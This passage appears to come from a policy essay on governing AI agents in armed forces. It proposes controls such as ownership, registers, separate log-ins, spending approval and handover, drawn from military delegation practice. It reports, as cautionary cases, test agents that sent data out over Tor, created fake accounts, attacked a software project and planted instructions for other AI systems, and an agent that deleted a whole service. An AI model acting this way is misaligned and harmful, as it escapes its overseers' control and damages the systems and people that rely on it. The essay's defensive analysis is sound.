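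AISI accepted part of the blame. It had chosen to allow open internet access, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as the models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, a general security alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, led staff to the agents. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

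The institute now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action. It also checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. On 23 October AISI published a follow-up examining why Mythos 5 tried to attack the software project.

The test was far more permissive than ordinary office work, and the institute saw no clear sign of similar conduct outside testing. The institute had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, so the incident does not show whether they would have obeyed such an instruction. But the institute concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. A line in Moreno's instructions such as "do not contact outside companies" would depend on that choice. A parts agent with no route to the open internet cannot create fake accounts,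 and one without permission to send outside mail cannot send any, whatever the model produces.

### What armed forces already do about delegated acts

Armed forces have long let one person act on another's behalf, and their arrangements for this are a better model for governing AI agents than their rules on phone use.

Delegated signing authority is the closest military precedent for an agent that acts for its user. In the US Army, an officer responsible for supplies can name soldiers who may sign for them, on a form that states what the soldiers may sign for and when that authority expires. The officer remains responsible. When a commander leaves, the successor issues new forms, so nobody keeps signing for the old one. An agent's permissions could likewise come from one named person, cover a stated kind of act and expire on a set date. The comparison fails when authority is misused, because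 a soldier can refuse an odd request and the Army can punish a soldier who abuses the form.

Standing orders for duty officers are a model for limiting AI agents that act without supervision. A ship's captain leaves orders that tell the officer on the bridge what to do alone and when to call. People do not always obey them, and after the destroyer Fitzgerald's 2017 collision, the US Navy found that the officer in charge of the bridge had not called the captain as procedure required. Software can enforce limits more strictly, for example by holding a purchase order above a set value until somebody approves it. But a good duty officer also wakes the captain when something happens that the orders do not cover, whereas an agent may carry on without asking.

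The rules for accountable property cover departures. Soldiers sign for a generator by name, and when a company changes commander, the new commander checks the property and signs for it. Someone who loses an item through neglect may have to pay for it, usually up to a month's basic pay. One person in the unit is therefore always responsible for the generator, whereas no one is responsible for an agent after its builder leaves. A generator changes little over a few months, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight if the supplier updates the model or a colleague edits a spreadsheet it uses, so its new owner has to test it as well as confirm that it is still there.

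Responsibility for an agent's acts can be divided the same way. The owner answers for the instructions, the data and any scheduled run. People who start a run answer for what they ask it to do and what they approve. Administrators answer for the access they grant, and the commander answers for letting an agent take that kind of action unattended. Sometimes nobody will be at fault, for instance when a model update causes an error that no reasonable test would have found.

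### The September 2026 software instruction

The newest official rule relevant to AI agents is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. It holds developers and development teams "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of code they produce with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads this as a sign that personnel could be held responsible if things go wrong.

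The instruction has no rules specifically for agents. It covers all kinds of software, including "low/no-code platforms" such as Agent Designer, and defines software as instructions that cause a computer to perform an operation, so an agent probably qualifies. Whether Moreno is a "developer" is less clear, because the text seems to be written for programmers, and someone who only uses a shared agent hasn't developed anything.

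One paragraph would be unworkable if applied literally. It requires organisations to assess the risks of each "AI-enabled capability", set measurable benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them. Even at an hour per agent, half a million agents would keep about 240 people busy for a year. Units will therefore either ignore the paragraph or apply it selectively, and it would be better to tell them how to select. An agent that only drafts needs an owner and an entry in a register, while one that can change something outside its own window needs all of the controls below.

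The Department of War's January strategy (2026) ordered a playbook for "rapid and secure" agent development, so more guidance may follow. The department's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for software teams, warns that adopting AI faster without better governance increases both output and risk.

### Eight controls, checked against the rules

Every agent should have a named owner who belongs to the unit that uses it. The September instruction comes close by making "development teams" accountable, but it does not require a named person or specify who takes over when a team breaks up.

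The unit also needs a register so that a new commander can find out which agents are running. It should state each agent's purpose and owner, what it can read, what it can do and when its permission expires. Much of this need not be done by hand. Google's *Create no code agents with Gemini Enterprise* notes that the commercial product registers new agents automatically. The instruction requires inventories of software licences and reports on custom-written code, which help managers who oversee large systems but would not lead anyone to Moreno's agent. *Expert-Driven AI-Assisted Development*, a procedure for specialists who build their own tools, includes a registry form for each tool, but the procedure's official status is unclear. A register could also switch off any agent that nobody has used for 90 days.

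If an agent works under Moreno's log-in, its actions look like Moreno's, so it should have its own log-in, linked to its owner's name. The instruction requires software to authenticate users and check what they may do, but it doesn't require separate accounts for agents. Google Cloud says that administrators can see an identifier for each agent, which could serve as a start. The DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026) announced that the department is replacing its paper form for access requests, and its implementation guide sets completion for the end of September 2027. The new workflow handles requests for people, and extending it to agents would mean units don't need a second system.

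The instruction already includes least permission, the rule that software gets only the access its task needs. The clearest military example comes from Army Cyber Command, which has been building agents to work on the Army's networks since April. In DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank describes treating each agent "just like a human operator". The agents practise in a sandbox, people check and retrain them, and the command then widens what they may do. Eubank says that none has strayed, which is encouraging, but he is the officer in charge. The task force also began with nearly a dozen people looking after a handful of roles, which a supply room with one agent and no specialist cannot copy.

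An agent that reads incoming mail needs particularly tight limits, because an outsider can hide instructions in a message and the model may follow them. In the British test, an agent planted such instructions for other AI systems to pick up. An agent that reads outside mail should therefore not also be able to send files. The data limits for GenAI.mil also apply, and an agent connected to a shared folder can break them with a file that no user chose.

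A person should approve any agent action that sends a message, deletes data or systems, or spends money. Breaking Defense cites a report that an Amazon agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when, without needing human permission, it deleted a whole service and started again instead of upgrading it. The September instruction requires human approval only when AI changes a part of a program that is critical to security or safety, which would not cover an email or a parts order. Army Cyber Command goes further for now, keeping a human involved in all of its agents' work while it decides, day by day, what they might do alone (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

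How well human approval works depends on the person approving. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that developers at a Navy weapons centre reject about 70 per cent of AI-written code before it goes into use. They know the subject and expect faults. A clerk who sees "Approve?" twenty times a day will soon click without reading, so the screen should state what the agent will do, such as what it will buy, for which trucks and at what price.

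Logs have to record more for an agent than for a chatbot. An investigator needs to know who or what started the run, which version of the instructions applied, which model answered, which files the agent opened and what it did. The September instruction makes AI tools for software development open to audit and requires a record of which models and versions developers used. That is a good basis, but it covers how people made the software and not what the software did on a given day.

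The largest gap is the handover of agents. The instruction tells organisations to manage software throughout its life but does not mention builders who move to another post. Administrators of Google's product can transfer a shared agent to a new owner. Soldiers already have to clear a list of offices before they leave a base, so units could add agent handover to that process. The new owner should test the agent on a few past cases with known answers before accepting it. If nobody will accept it, the unit should switch it off.

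Somebody on duty must also be able to stop an agent at any hour. Google's product lets owners and administrators suspend or disable an agent, but the owner may be asleep and the administrator may work for another command. The September instruction calls for ways to recover from faults and restore an earlier state, but does not specify who may halt an agent. A duty officer can halt an agent without understanding it if the unit has given the officer permission and a control to do so, though this will not recall emails the agent has already sent.

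### Forty sets of brakes

In the hypothetical maintenance company, the administrator has connected the agent to the ordering system, and the commander, Captain Adeyemi, has let it submit orders by itself. The unit has only one of the eight controls, a log.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Moreno builds the agent and shares it with the supply room | Approval for anything that spends |
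| July | Specialist Lin adds a line: if a part is out of stock, order the listed substitute | An owner who tests each change |
| August | Moreno moves to South Korea | Handover |
| September | The battalion fits newer brakes to its trucks, and nobody updates the spreadsheet | A register that the mechanics can search |
| 5 October, 2 a.m. | A scheduled run finds the usual brake set out of stock and orders 40 substitutes for $62,000 | A spending limit |
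| 14 October | The boxes arrive and the parts do not fit | Nothing, although the log helps to explain it |

The agent had been using Moreno's log-in, which still worked because GenAI.mil accounts belong to the person, not the unit. The ordering system therefore lists Moreno as the person who placed the order, though Moreno was working on another continent at the time. Adeyemi first calls the wrong person, and three trucks stay off the road while the company sends the parts back.

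Moreno tested the agent, shared it with permission and left instructions that were correct at the time. No rule required a handover, so punishing Moreno would be unfair. Lin's line was reasonable too, though Lin should have checked the substitutes in the spreadsheet. A sergeant can deal with that by showing Lin how. The mechanics did not know that an agent existed.

Adeyemi let software spend money unattended and did not ask who would look after it when its builder left. The battalion commander could counsel Adeyemi in writing and order every company to list its agents and their owners. A charge of dereliction would be hard to prove, because no one had given Adeyemi that duty before the order. A captain who ignored the order and later had the same accident would have a much weaker defence.

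With the controls in place, Sergeant Okafor would have taken over the agent in August and seen the brake order waiting for approval on Monday morning. Okafor might still have approved it, since the part number was in the spreadsheet and the trucks did need brakes. But with a limit of $5,000 on each order, the company would have mistakenly ordered three sets instead of forty.
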